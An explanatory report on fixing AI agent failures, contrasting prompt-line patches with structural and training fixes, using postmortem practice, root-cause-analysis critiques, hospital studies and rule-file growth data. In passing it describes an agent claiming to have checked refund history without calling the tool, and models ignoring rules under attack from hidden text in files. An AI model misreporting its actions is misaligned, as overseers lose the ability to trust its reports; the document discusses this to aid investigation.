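# Patching AI agents with added rules versus fixing underlying causes

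## How deployed agents are instructed, repaired and investigated

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell, a database or an email account. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and file expenses. Sometimes an agent does something nobody wanted, like deleting the wrong files or paying a bill twice, and the quickest repair is to add a sentence to its instructions forbidding it. When the instructions are for people, engineers who run large computer services think poorly of this kind of repair and prefer to change the system so that the mistake becomes impossible or harmless. After a serious failure, they also investigate and write up what they find. Whether their preference carries over to agents depends on how instructions reach the model and what else in the system can be changed.

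### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model combines the user's request with standing text and sends the result, the prompt, to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The model cannot run the command itself, so the software runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the prompt back. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls until the model returns a final message.

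That surrounding software is called the harness. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses the word narrowly, for instructions and guardrails, and counts tools separately. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses it for the whole scaffold through which a model receives context, uses tools and affects anything outside itself. The wider sense is more useful for thinking about repairs.

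In this arrangement, a rule is one piece of text among others in the prompt. Codex labels each item with a role to indicate how much weight it should have, ranked from system through developer and user down to assistant. A rule file can rank fairly low. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passes its rule file, CLAUDE.md, to the model as a user message after the system prompt. Tool outputs then accumulate behind it. As the prompt nears the limit of the context window, the most text the model can take at once, the harness replaces the history with a summary, which may omit an instruction given only in conversation. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the documentation on rule files and memory, describes both as "context, not enforced configuration".

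Nothing in the basic loop checks the model's output against the rules in the prompt. But every tool call passes through the harness, and code there can block the call regardless of what the model has produced.

### Places to make a change, and who controls them

| Place | What changes there | Who controls it | Does it hold if the model does not comply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | The model itself, through data and rewards | Developer | No, it shifts tendencies |
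| System prompt | Standing instructions ahead of any request | Developer for part, operator for the rest | No |
| Rule file | Instructions kept with a project | Operator, often anyone on the team | No |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions | The agent writes them; people can edit them | No |
| Tools | Which actions exist and what each accepts | Whoever owns the tool | Yes |
| Permissions | Which calls run, need approval or fail | Operator, and users within limits | Yes |
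| Automatic checks | Code that runs at fixed points, such as before a tool call | Operator | Yes, if it is plain code |

The developer trains the model, and the operator deploys an agent built on it. One company can do both, but most operators pay to use another company's model. Dingler (2026) notes in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* that customers who use a model through a programming interface typically lack access to its internals. Some developers sell fine-tuning, which adjusts a copy of the model on the customer's own examples, but the customer cannot change the original training. Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026) point out in *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* that a previously reliable prompt may behave differently after the developer updates the model, even if the operator has not changed the prompt.

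Unlike the other entries in the table, memory can gain rules that no person wrote. By default, Claude Code saves notes on the corrections users give it. At the start of each session, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to those notes, whichever is less.

The "yes" answers have limits too. Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, so third-party tools need their own guardrails. Anthropic offers hooks, which are automatic checks that run at set points in a session. Most run ordinary code, but some use a model to make the decision, which brings back the uncertainty the check was meant to remove.

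Repairs fall into three kinds according to where people make them. An instruction patch is a sentence added to a system prompt, rule file or memory in response to a failure. A structural fix changes tools, permissions, code checks or surrounding systems, and works whether or not the model complies. A training fix changes the training data, the rewards or the model.

### An invented example: the refund paid twice

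Suppose an online shop runs a support agent on a rented model. A customer reports a broken kettle, and the agent calls the payment tool to refund £40. The payment service sends the money, but its confirmation arrives too late, so the harness adds "request timed out" to the prompt. That message doesn't show whether the money was sent. The model requests the same call again, and the customer receives £80.

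The shop's support lead opens the system prompt and adds the line "Never refund an order twice. Check the refund history first." This instruction patch takes five minutes and adds a few words to the prompt in every later conversation. It covers only this agent, and it works only if the model follows it and the refund history is up to date, which it may not be during a timeout. A clerk or a second agent using the same payment tool can still refund an order twice. The instruction may also block a fair request for a second refund from a customer whose order contained two broken items.

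For a structural fix, the shop's engineers change the payment tool so that each claim carries a unique reference. When a second call arrives with the same reference, the tool returns the result of the first call and sends no money. Such an operation is called idempotent, meaning that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. The work might take a few days with testing, or much longer if an outside company owns the tool. The fix covers every caller, human or machine, but it depends on how the reference is chosen. If the harness generates a new one at each attempt, the duplicate goes through, and if it uses the bare order number, the customer with two broken items never gets the second refund. The fix also doesn't change the model's habit of repeating a call after an ambiguous error, so the same problem may appear next in the tool that ships replacement kettles.

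The shop can report the problem and wait, but only the developer can change that habit at its source. A training fix would mean building many practice tasks in which a tool fails ambiguously, and rewarding the model for finding out what happened before it tries again. Anthropic does something comparable for unclear requests by constructing ambiguous scenarios in training and reinforcing the model for pausing rather than assuming. Such a fix could help every operator with every tool, including the shipping tool, though it would only make the model more likely to check, not guarantee that it does. It would require data, computing time, tests for side effects and a new release of the model.

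Google's engineers use structural controls for agents that work on the company's live services. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes agents that have no standing access and must send risky requests, such as taking a group of servers out of use, through a separate control layer. That layer checks spare capacity and applies the same limits to agents as to humans. Any system an agent works with must also support a dry run, which predicts the effect of an action before anything changes.

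### The postmortem

"SRE" in that title stands for site reliability engineering, Google's discipline for keeping large services running. After a significant failure, its engineers write a postmortem, a document that records what happened, how much harm it did, how people stopped it, what caused it and what will change. In *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the 2016 SRE handbook, Google asks teams to decide in advance which events require one. Common triggers include any data loss and a failure that the monitoring missed.

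Writing comes after mitigation, which is any step that limits harm now, even if the cause is unknown. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* advises engineers in a major outage to resist the instinct to look for the root cause first. They should instead start by diverting traffic, switching off a subsystem or freezing the system, and save the logs as they go. The shop could similarly send all refunds to a human for the afternoon.

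Then the team reconstructs a timeline and separates the trigger from the causes. Google's *Example Postmortem* does this for a made-up outage in which the discovery of a new Shakespeare sonnet sends 88 times the usual traffic to a Shakespeare search engine, and the service goes down for 66 minutes. The surge is the trigger. The causes are the exceptional load and a software fault that leaks resources whenever a search word is missing from the index. The leak had existed before, at a rate too low for anyone to notice. In the refund case, the slow payment service is the trigger, and the contributing factors are a tool that accepts repeated requests, an error message that leaves the outcome unclear, and a model that tries again.

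The action items come last, each with a named owner. Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017), in *Postmortem Action Items*, sort them by purpose (investigate, mitigate, repair, detect, prevent) and say every plan should contain at least mitigation and prevention. They recommend automated fixes over anything that needs continuing human attention. One of their examples of bad wording, "Make sure engineer checks that database schema can be parsed before updating", is an instruction patch for a person. They replace it with an automated check that runs before any change to the schema (the layout of the database).

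Google writes postmortems without blaming individuals. One reason is that people who fear punishment hide what they know. The other is a view about what is worth changing: "You can't 'fix' people, but you can fix systems and processes". This applies less neatly to agents, because a developer can to some extent fix a model. An operator who rents one mostly cannot, and for that operator the model is like the sleepy engineer at four in the morning whom Lunney and colleagues tell designers to plan for. Investigators can stop too early if they accept "the model ignored the rule" as an explanation, just as they do when they accept "human error".

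Google credits postmortems with fewer outages but gives no figures. The best evidence of how well they work is a single case in the company's later workbook, in a chapter also titled *Postmortem Culture*. Engineers retried a failed job that was retiring one rack of servers. On the second run the list of machines was empty, a bug caused the software to treat an empty list as "no filter", and within minutes the job had erased the disks of every server of that type worldwide. The engineers spent several weeks adding checks and making the process idempotent, the same kind of structural fix as in the kettle refund example, on a larger scale. A similar incident occurred three years later, but Google reports that the earlier fixes had greatly reduced its extent.

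To get from a trigger to causes, many teams use the five whys, a technique from manufacturing. The investigator states the failure, asks why it happened, asks the same of the answer, and continues for about five rounds until an answer names something worth changing. For the refund it might go like this:

1. Why did the customer receive £80? The agent called the payment tool twice.
2. Why twice? The first call returned an error that left the outcome open.
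3. Why did the second call pay out? The tool treats every call as a new refund.
4. Why? Its programmers built it for clerks, whose screen disabled the button after one click.
5. Why did nobody add that protection for the agent? The shop has no review step for connecting an old tool to an agent.

A different investigator using the same method could answer the second question with "no rule told it not to", which would lead to the instruction patch. Critics of root-cause analysis emphasize this freedom to choose the answer.

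### The case for adding a sentence

Instruction patches have advantages. According to Anthropic, prompting gives near-instant results, while fine-tuning can take hours or even days. Anybody who can edit text can write a patch, and can delete it if it does harm. For a £40 mistake that may never recur, a postmortem and a week of engineering would probably be a waste.

An added instruction is also sometimes the only fix available, because the operator may control neither the model nor the payment tool. And many requirements cannot be written as code. A check can stop a second payment, but it takes judgement to recognise that a reply to a bereaved customer is too curt. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code to add to the rule file when the agent makes the same mistake a second time. For things that must never happen, however, Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) says that "an instruction is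 the wrong tool" and recommends hooks and permissions instead.

Reliability engineers accept quick fixes. Lunney and colleagues consider it a mistake to plan only to eliminate a failure without also planning to reduce its harm, and they ask for a balance of "Band-Aid" repairs and redesign. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* goes further by proposing that teams be judged on their time to mitigate rather than their time to fix. But that argument supports measures that work before anyone understands the problem, such as switching off the refund tool. The rule "Never refund an order twice" already depends on a diagnosis, and a support lead who misread the logs could write the wrong rule as quickly as the right one.

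Dingler observes that tests for ordinary code cost almost nothing to run, whereas testing a prompt properly means paying for many model calls on every run. Since editing a prompt is still nearly free, teams make changes without testing them. Sources also disagree about how long a patch lasts. Anthropic holds that prompts usually carry over to new model versions unchanged, but Dingler cites a measurement in which the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 on one fixed task fell from 84% to 51% between two versions released three months apart in 2023. This result, from a single task on an old model, shows that a working prompt can stop working but not how often that happens.

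### Three claims about added rules

Complaints about instruction patches usually run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim about added rules is that they accumulate. This is plausible because an incident gives someone a reason to add a line, and no comparable event gives anyone a reason to remove one. Anthropic describes shared rule files in which every team appends instructions "and nothing gets deleted". Hydari and colleagues call the result a prompt cascade, in which local additions such as "do not promise refunds" build up until nobody can safely edit the whole. Both accounts come from experience with such systems and contain no counts. Testing the claim requires tracking files over time, as researchers have done with public code repositories. Growth alone would not prove harm, since a file may be long because the project is complicated.

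Rules may also fail to prevent recurrence, either because the model does not follow them or because the next failure takes a form they do not cover. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude follows such instructions most of the time but can fail to do so in long sessions, in ambiguous situations or under attack from text hidden in a file. The company also warns that longer rule files reduce compliance. If so, adding more rules could itself contribute to failures.

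A short period without duplicate refunds after the patch is weak evidence that it worked. If the shop issues 100 refunds a day and one in a thousand goes out twice, a week brings 0.7 duplicates on average. The chance of a week with none is 0.999 to the power of 700, or about 50%, even if the patch does nothing. A better test is counterfactual replay, which means forcing the timeout in a test copy of the system, running the task many times with and without the new sentence, and comparing the results. Removing a line from a prompt to measure its effect is called ablation.

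The remaining claim, that rules hide causes, is the hardest to test, and it is in tension with the claim about prevention. A rule that fails completely leaves the problem visible, but one that works removes the symptom and the error reports that would have led someone to the payment tool, which still accepts duplicates from every other caller. A rule that partly works may be even worse for the investigator, because the failure becomes rare enough to look like bad luck.

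Teams can also lose track of a cause when they close the ticket. Once the support lead has added the sentence to the prompt and the ticket is marked "fixed", nobody is responsible for finding out why the tool pays twice, and the next team to connect an agent to it has no earlier findings to use. Closing the ticket causes this, so a team that patched the prompt and kept the investigation open would avoid it.

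The reason for a rule can also get lost. Dingler describes prompts full of phrases whose purpose nobody remembers, such as "do not apologize" or a stray "IMPORTANT!!!". A later maintainer who finds "never refund an order twice" cannot tell whether it guards against a timeout, fraud or a fault that engineers repaired a year ago, so the safe choice is to leave it in. In CLAUDE.md, whoever adds a rule can record the incident and date in a comment beside it. This doesn't lengthen the prompt, because Claude Code strips comments before the text reaches the model.

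## Objections to root-cause analysis, and the record of new rules as a remedy

Two investigators can read the same logs and disagree about why the shop refunded £80, with one blaming a payment tool that accepts duplicates and the other a missing rule. Some safety researchers attribute such disagreements to root-cause analysis itself, not to careless investigators. Their examples come mostly from hospitals, aviation and power generation. If they are right, "find the root cause" is poor advice for a team deciding whether to patch a prompt, and patches are harder to distinguish from proper fixes than reliability engineers suggest.

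### Many contributors, one accident

Richard Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* argues in 18 short points that naming a root cause is "fundamentally wrong". Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago, observes that people protect hazardous systems with defences such as backup equipment, training and procedures. These stop most faults, so a catastrophe happens only when several small faults combine, each necessary but not sufficient alone. The system always contains such flaws, because removing them all would cost too much and nobody can easily tell in advance which ones matter. Cook concludes that people name a root cause because of a social need to blame something specific.

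The premises are hard to dispute for a hospital, but they don't fully support his conclusion. If every contributor was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented the accident. Suppose the shop's payment service sends the money and then times out on one refund in 500, the model retries half the time, and the tool always pays again. One refund in 1,000 then goes out twice. A rule that makes the model retry only a tenth of the time cuts this to one in 5,000, and a tool that rejects repeat requests cuts it to zero. The shop can't tell from the accident alone which to change. It has to compare the cost and effect of each fix, because a shop with two engineers has to choose.

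Cook's fifteenth point is a better objection. He argues that the same accident was already very unlikely to recur, because the mixture of hidden flaws keeps changing, so a remedy that blocks the last step before the harm adds little safety. Worse, remedies usually add complexity and coupling (ties between parts that let trouble in one spread to another). Structural fixes can have this problem as well as rules. For example, if a payment tool checks every claim reference against a database of old ones, the shop can't refund anybody when that database is down.

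The point about identical accidents applies poorly to software, though. A payment tool that accepts duplicates will accept them every time, from any caller, whereas a surgical team never treats quite the same patient twice. Some faults do have a dominant cause, meaning that one condition is involved in nearly every occurrence and removing it would end them.

Good postmortems already list more than one cause. Google's example postmortem, about a fictional Shakespeare outage, lists two. Engineers still often name just one. In *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (Kitchen Soap, 2012), the software engineer John Allspaw suggests this may be partly because staff who are uncomfortable talking about failure want to finish the investigation, and partly because some failures are too complicated for one person to keep in mind.

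### What investigators look for, and what they already know

Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, calls what happened to the two investigators "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". Allspaw quotes him in *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014), a Kitchen Soap blog post that collects many of these criticisms, and adds that what you look for is also what you fix. With agents, someone who thinks behaviour comes from the system prompt will look there for a missing sentence after a failure. They will always find one, since no prompt forbids everything, so finding it does not explain why that particular failure happened.

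Hollnagel also distinguishes work as imagined from work as done. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of his argument, designers and managers far from a task imagine it differently from how the mechanics and pilots who do it find it. The shop's rule, "Check the refund history first", is work as imagined. If the history lags by a few minutes during a timeout, an agent that follows the rule exactly can still pay twice. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, warns that people who take the imagined version as correct end up looking only at deviations from it. An investigator who read the shop's logs this way would check whether the agent obeyed the rule, but might never ask whether obeying it would have helped.

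But every investigator has to start with some idea of where to look, so Hollnagel's principle applies to his own methods too. It is a much better reason to test several ideas than to give up on causes.

Sidney Dekker, whose books on human error Allspaw draws on heavily, goes further in a passage Allspaw quotes: "Cause is something we construct, not find". Much of his reasoning concerns hindsight. Once people know an outcome, they pick out the events that seem to lead to it and drop the rest, and the worse the outcome, the more blameworthy the earlier acts look. To someone who knows that £80 went out, "request timed out" reads as an obvious warning. But if no money had moved in most earlier timeouts, retrying was usually right. Dekker wants investigators to find out why an action made sense at the time. Cook also calls hindsight bias the main obstacle to investigating accidents.

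Hindsight distorts judgements about what somebody should have noticed, but it has less effect on judgements about how a system works. The shop's engineers can test whether the payment tool pays the same claim twice by submitting one twice, and the result doesn't depend on how much money went missing. People construct the list of causes by choosing what goes on it, but each entry is still true or false.

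### "How" in place of "why"

Allspaw objects specifically to the five whys. In his example, a server fails because an engineer didn't know how to use an obscure subsystem and used it wrongly, and further whys lead to poor training and the manager responsible for it. Each round keeps one answer and discards the others, and asking why easily turns into asking who was responsible. Allspaw would rather ask engineers how they did the work, including how they tested the code, what made them confident in it, and how much time they had. Those answers lead to more useful questions, such as how to make it difficult to release that code by accident. He also suggests trying the five whys on a success. Nobody would accept a single reason why a service stayed up, so it is odd to expect one for an outage.

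Professional investigators replied under the post. Bill Wilson objected that complexity makes causes hard to trace but doesn't eliminate them, and said that his field had moved beyond single causal chains years ago. Allspaw answered that web engineering hadn't. Another reader asked how a company with limited staff should choose what to act on from a long list of causes, and pointed out that any way of choosing reintroduces bias. Allspaw agreed, and called that judgement "a feature, not a bug". This is a large concession, because a team that ranks ten contributing causes and fixes the top one is doing something close to what he criticises, but later and with more information.

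Someone else asked for practical examples of the five whys failing. The post's only example is the server story, which Allspaw himself calls a straw man, so his claim that such methods make learning harder rests on argument rather than a comparison of results. The five whys about the refund led to a useful finding, that there was no review step for connecting old tools to agents, but the method does nothing to stop an investigator who wants to end the chain early.

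One investigator who shares Allspaw's dislike of the method explained how it gets its good reputation. A team answers the five questions, the problem doesn't recur, and the team credits the method, although the problem "didn't happen again because it just didn't". Instruction patches can get undeserved credit in the same way, when the failure would not have recurred even without them.

### Accidents without a broken part

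Nancy Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, treats safety and reliability as different properties. In her wider work she describes accidents as failures of control. A machine, program, procedure or regulator has to keep a hazardous process within safe limits, and an accident means that this control was inadequate, even if no part broke. In the refund case the payment service was slow, but every other part did roughly what its makers intended. The system lacked a limit of one payment per claim and feedback to the model on whether the payment had gone through.

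Leveson also explains why a chain of causes stops where it does, in a passage from an earlier book that Allspaw quotes. Investigators may stop at a familiar kind of event, a departure from some standard, a politically acceptable cause, or the first thing they feel somebody can correct. Sometimes they can't trace events any further back, which often happens when they reach a human operator, because a person's thinking is hard to reconstruct. An operator who rents a model has the same difficulty, and can often use the logs to trace a failure only as far back as the model ignoring the rule.

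Stopping at the first correctable thing is a reasonable policy for anyone who has to act, even if it sounds arbitrary on that list. The shop can't retrain its model but can change the payment tool, so it stops at the tool. With agents, however, the first thing anybody can correct is nearly always the prompt. Investigators who follow this policy without also asking how well the correction would work will almost always end up adding a sentence to the prompt.

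These critics disagree with one another. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) contrasts traditional "Safety-I", which concentrates on what goes wrong, with an approach that also studies how work usually goes right. Leveson replies that Hollnagel's Safety-I bears little resemblance to real safety engineering.

### What hospitals did after their investigations

None of this shows that investigations ending in rules do badly in practice. The best record on that question comes from hospitals. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required root-cause analyses of the most serious events since 1997.

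In *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017) reviewed all 302 root cause analyses that one 750-bed teaching hospital carried out between 2001 and 2008. In 196, the team proposed no remedy. The other 106 produced 499 remedies. (The paper's abstract gives 731, but its percentages only work with 499.) Training was the most common remedy, with 100, followed by process changes with 98 and reminders of existing policy with 76. Training, reminders, policy changes (44) and staff counselling (34) together made up about half of the total. Changes to the physical environment, the computer systems or the institution made up 11%.

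The reminders are most like a line in a system prompt. After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one team wrote that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence". It blamed human error and proposed to stress the policy again at two staff meetings. Over the period, the hospital investigated 25 cases of objects left inside patients, 13 errors in giving medication, and nine operations or procedures at the wrong site. The researchers think the events kept recurring because the remedies were poor.

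They may be right, but the data can't establish it. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so 25 cases in eight years is roughly one in 11,000, and nobody knows what the rate would have been without the meetings and memos. The study also doesn't match remedies to later events, so it can't show that cases with weak remedies recurred more often than cases with strong ones. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that no trials have tested the process or the remedies it produces.

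*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a routine cataract operation in which the surgeon implanted the wrong lens. Investigators found that two lenses had been in the room, one brought by the surgeon and a wrong one brought by an assistant, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol stressing that the surgeon was responsible for choosing the lens, and added a training programme, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later, a different surgeon in the same hospital picked the wrong lens and implanted it in another patient. The protocol had settled who should choose the lens, but a wrong one could still be implanted.

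Peerally and colleagues list eight problems with the way hospitals use root-cause analysis. Local staff carry out the investigations against a deadline and may settle on whatever cause suits everyone. Estimates of how many recommended actions hospitals implement range from 45% to 70%, so some remedies fail because nobody applies them. An instruction patch does better than a hospital policy in this respect, since a sentence added to a system prompt takes effect in the next conversation. In another of the eight, which they call the problem of many hands, part of the hazard may lie with a drug or equipment supplier that the hospital doesn't control, but the hospital is still left to fix all of it. Anyone who builds an agent on a rented model faces a similar problem.

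They still call root-cause analysis promising. Patient Safety Solutions' newsletter, *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, calls it probably the most important learning tool for an organisation with a good safety culture, and recommends that hospitals use it on near misses too. The disagreement in medicine is largely about what teams do at the end of an investigation.

### Ranking the remedies

The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) tries to fix that last step. The "2" stands for "squared" because the guide adds a second A, for action. It tells teams to look for several contributing factors, and it does not accept "human error" as a root cause, on the grounds that if a well-trained person made the mistake in ordinary conditions, something in those conditions contributed. It ranks remedies by how much they rely on people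 remembering to do the right thing. The guide covers only health care, so the right-hand column below adds rough equivalents for an agent.

| Rank | Hospital example | Rough equivalent for an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger | Tubing that physically fits only the correct connector | A payment tool that won't pay the same claim twice |
| Stronger | Removing unnecessary steps from a process | Deleting a rule that contradicts another |
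| Intermediate | Two nurses calculate a high-risk dose independently | Two models work out the refund separately and code compares the answers |
| Intermediate | A computer alert when two drugs interact | The harness warns that this order already has a refund |
| Weaker | One person reviews another's calculation | A second model reads the first one's answer and approves it |
| Weaker | A memo to check drip sites every two hours | A line in the system prompt |

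The tubing is an example of a forcing function, a design that makes the wrong action impossible. The guide puts new policies, warnings and training in its lowest rank, as weak remedies. It accepts that hospitals often need them to set expectations and to cover the time until something stronger is ready, but says they are unlikely to be enough alone. Every review should produce at least one remedy from the upper two ranks. Few people who add a line to a prompt set a date for checking whether it worked, but the guide says every remedy needs a measure, a date and a named person, because the whole exercise may be pointless without measurement.

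"Training" in this ranking means teaching staff, and its low rank doesn't apply to retraining a model. The guide distrusts staff training because retraining the nurse who made the mistake does nothing about the other nurses, and because wider training fades as people leave and forget. Retraining a model changes every copy that runs the new version, and that version doesn't lose the change over time. A training fix still only changes how likely the model is to behave in a certain way, so it would rank below the strongest remedies but above the memo.

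The evidence for the ranking is engineering experience and expert judgement. The US Department of Veterans Affairs adapted it in 2001 from a similar scheme for protecting workers, and the National Patient Safety Foundation cites more than 50 years of use in dangerous industries. Kellogg and colleagues add a model of which remedies work and last, which they built with front-line staff and safety experts. The ranking makes sense as a default, but this evidence doesn't prove that a particular prompt line will fail.

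### Rules that nobody takes away

If investigations mostly end in new rules, and rules mostly stay, the rules should pile up. In 2018 Rae and colleagues gave the name "safety clutter" to procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do nothing to make the work safer. *Safety clutter*, a study of American construction by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues published in June 2026, summarises that account of how clutter arises. Organisations duplicate an existing activity, apply a rule outside the setting it was meant for, or specify a simple task in too much detail. Clutter keeps growing because adding a task is easier than removing one, and because accidents and outside pressure keep prompting additions while almost nothing prompts a review.

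Raheemy and colleagues ran three day-long discussions with 29 experienced safety staff, and one of the researchers spent about 200 hours on 11 building sites. People there described much the same thing. One supervisor's crew had heard about the dangers of heat in three meetings in one day, all for the same task. A superintendent complained, "They just add stuff without actually seeing if it works or not." Others described accidents that led to repeat training and to blanket requirements for people whose work didn't carry the risk. Many useless requirements had begun as sensible answers to real problems and stayed after the problems had changed.

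David Provan, who worked with Rae on the original research, describes an extreme case in *Safety clutter and what to do about it* (2020), a talk for Queensland's state safety regulator. Managers at a mine were proud that workers filled in hundreds of risk cards a day. Provan and the staff went through a month's worth, about 8,000 cards, and found two that named a hazard. The same man had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine, and on the third day he did the job anyway. Another company had fitted every vehicle with live tracking but kept using a paper form for planned car journeys until Provan asked why.

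Provan argues that people don't delete these rules because anyone who questions a safety rule looks as if they don't care about safety. The trade site myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* reports that none of the organisations in the research demanded evidence before adding an activity. It also warns that even deliberate attempts to simplify tend to produce over-general rules.

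This research relies mostly on what practitioners say is useless, and they could be wrong about a precaution that matters once in ten years. Raheemy and colleagues accept that nobody has shown that clutter directly causes serious injuries. They also insist that an activity can be clutter on one site and valuable on another, and that most clutter comes from clumsy but fixable design, which is a reason not to delete things wholesale. Provan says flatly that clutter makes organisations less safe. His reasons are plausible, for instance that workers who need a permit for every job stop noticing which jobs are dangerous, but he gives no injury figures.

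Older work on written rules is more mixed. Raheemy and colleagues cite Hale and Borys (2013) for the concern that following rules can shift an organisation's attention to keeping documents and meeting benchmarks, and away from the risks that matter most in its own work. In *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), March, Schulz and Zhou traced Stanford University's written rules across many decades and found that new rules appeared more slowly as the existing stock grew. One explanation is that existing rules handle problems that would otherwise have prompted new ones. So rules don't necessarily keep accumulating, and an agent's rule file might level off too.

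### Where the comparison with agents holds, and where it breaks

Much of this also applies to agents. Someone who deletes "never refund an order twice" takes the blame for the next double refund, but nobody is blamed for leaving it in and keeping the prompt slightly longer. Too many rules cause problems in both settings, though perhaps for different reasons. Builders get cynical about pointless forms. Anthropic says long rule files reduce Claude's compliance, which can happen without cynicism. The risk cards also have a counterpart in an agent that writes "I checked the refund history" without having called the tool. An investigator can check this more easily than Provan could at the mine, because the log records every tool call.

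Investigators of agents have another advantage over accident investigators. Allspaw warns that investigators can't pause and rewind reality, so they depend on imperfect memories. An agent's harness can keep the exact text that the model received before each decision. With that text and a test copy of the payment system, the shop can run a counterfactual replay a thousand times. Each replay gives the model no information about earlier attempts or their outcomes, so hindsight can't affect its behaviour, though it can still affect the person who decides what to test.

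At 100 refunds a day and one timeout in 500 refunds, the shop would wait about 500 days to see 100 timeouts in normal business. In a test, it could force 200 in an afternoon, 100 with the new rule and 100 without it. If the model retries 50 times without the rule and 10 times with it, the rule prevents most of the retries but leaves one in five. A hospital can't repeat an operation on the same patient 200 times to test whether a poster about double checks makes a difference, which is why the evidence on hospital rules is still so weak after decades. Developers can run repeated tests on a prompt, so they don't have to accept evidence that weak.

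Developers can also test the effect of deleting a rule. Provan recommends stopping a safety activity as a test, but admits that this is very hard to do in a real company. Removing a rule from a test copy of an agent puts nobody at risk.

As Cook points out, causes can act jointly, so testing the removal of one rule at a time can miss rules that matter. Suppose two rules in the prompt each prevent the double refund, one about timeouts and one about checking the history. Removing either alone changes nothing, because the other still works, so both would appear useless. Deleting both would then bring the failure back. Testing pairs catches this but takes many more runs. With 200 runs per test, a prompt with 40 rules needs 8,000 runs to test every rule and 156,000 to test every pair.

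Replay also covers only what the test copy contains. It can show whether a sentence in the prompt changes what the model does after a timeout, but not why the shop connected a tool built for clerks to an agent without a review, or why the support lead had the authority to edit the prompt but not to ask for an engineer's time. Somebody still has to talk to people to find those things out, and the critics' warnings about hindsight and early stopping apply in full to that part of the investigation.

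## How agent rule files grow: evidence from 1,867 code repositories

The evidence that safety rules pile up on building sites comes mostly from asking the people who work there, but researchers can directly count the rules given to AI agents. Programmers usually keep these rules in a file such as CLAUDE.md, in the same repository as their code. The repository stores every past version of the file, so researchers can see when someone added each rule and whether anyone later removed it.

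### Counting rules over a file's history

In *Agent READMEs* (2025), Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues collected 2,303 rule files for three coding agents from 1,925 public code repositories on GitHub. They then read 100 random commits (saved batches of changes) that altered an existing rule file. Of these, 66 added instructions and 32 reworded existing ones. The researchers recorded only 19 deletions.

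In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) started from the same list of repositories but tracked individual instructions instead of whole files. A program split every version of every file into separate commands, such as "run the tests before committing", and matched them from one version to the next, allowing for small changes in wording. This gave 247,694 instruction lifetimes across 1,867 repositories, each running from the commit that added the instruction to the commit that removed it, or to the end of the record.

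Files that changed grew by 226% on average, more than tripling in size. Outside large rewrites, each commit added a net 4.7 instructions. The median file ended with 39 instructions, and one file in ten had 131 or more.

The median file with more than one version grew by only about 19%, so a minority of files that grew enormously must account for most of the 226% average. About 64% of repositories gained instructions and 27% lost them. Growth also slowed, with files gaining on average 103% by a quarter of the way through their history, 179% by the halfway point, 206% by three quarters and 222% by the end. Chakrabarti describes the growth as unbounded. These averages don't clearly show this, but they include files that somebody had cut back. The slowdown looks a little like the one in the growth of Stanford University's written rules.

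Most instruction removals (67.2%) happen in rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as commits that remove at least three quarters of a file's instructions. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, and nearly a third of rewrites left the file empty. Only 5% of the commit messages mentioned the file's length, and none mentioned that the file had stopped working.

Chakrabarti also reports that files grow faster after a rewrite than before it, based on 52 files with at least ten commits on either side. These files typically grew by 2.8% per commit before the rewrite, lost 73.1% of their instructions, and then grew by 4.8% per commit. Because they were much smaller after the rewrite, their absolute growth was slower despite the higher percentage. If a file's size just before the rewrite is set to 100, it grew from 79 to 100 in the ten commits before and from 27 to 39 in the ten after.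 Among the 111 files with at least five commits on either side, growth over those five commits was faster after the rewrite even in absolute terms (18 against 11), so people may put rules back quickly at first. The speed-up disappears under the loosest of three definitions of a rewrite. It's safer to conclude only that files start growing again after a rewrite.

By contrast, *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,110 .cursorrules files, an older format for the AI code editor Cursor, and found that 67.3% had never changed after they were created. Another 16.1% had changed once. Most belonged to tiny projects, with a single contributor in 68.5% of the repositories and a median of 29 commits per repository. Cursor also declared the format obsolete in February 2025, so some teams probably moved their rules elsewhere.

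Both findings can be right, because the samples differ. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues left out repositories with fewer than five stars (GitHub's version of a "like"), and Chakrabarti's growth figures leave out files with only one version. Rule files seem to grow in projects that people keep working on and stay unchanged in the many projects that people try out and drop. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), another study of Cursor rules, suggests that developers may even trim their rules as a project matures, but the evidence is weak because it compares projects of different ages instead of following the same projects over time.

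### Why a rule is easier to add than to delete

Chakrabarti's explanation starts with how much easier it is to add a rule than to notice the harm it does. The support lead can write "never refund an order twice" in a minute, while the failure is fresh. If the extra line makes the agent slightly worse at following the other lines, the harm is spread over every later conversation and nobody can trace it back to that line.

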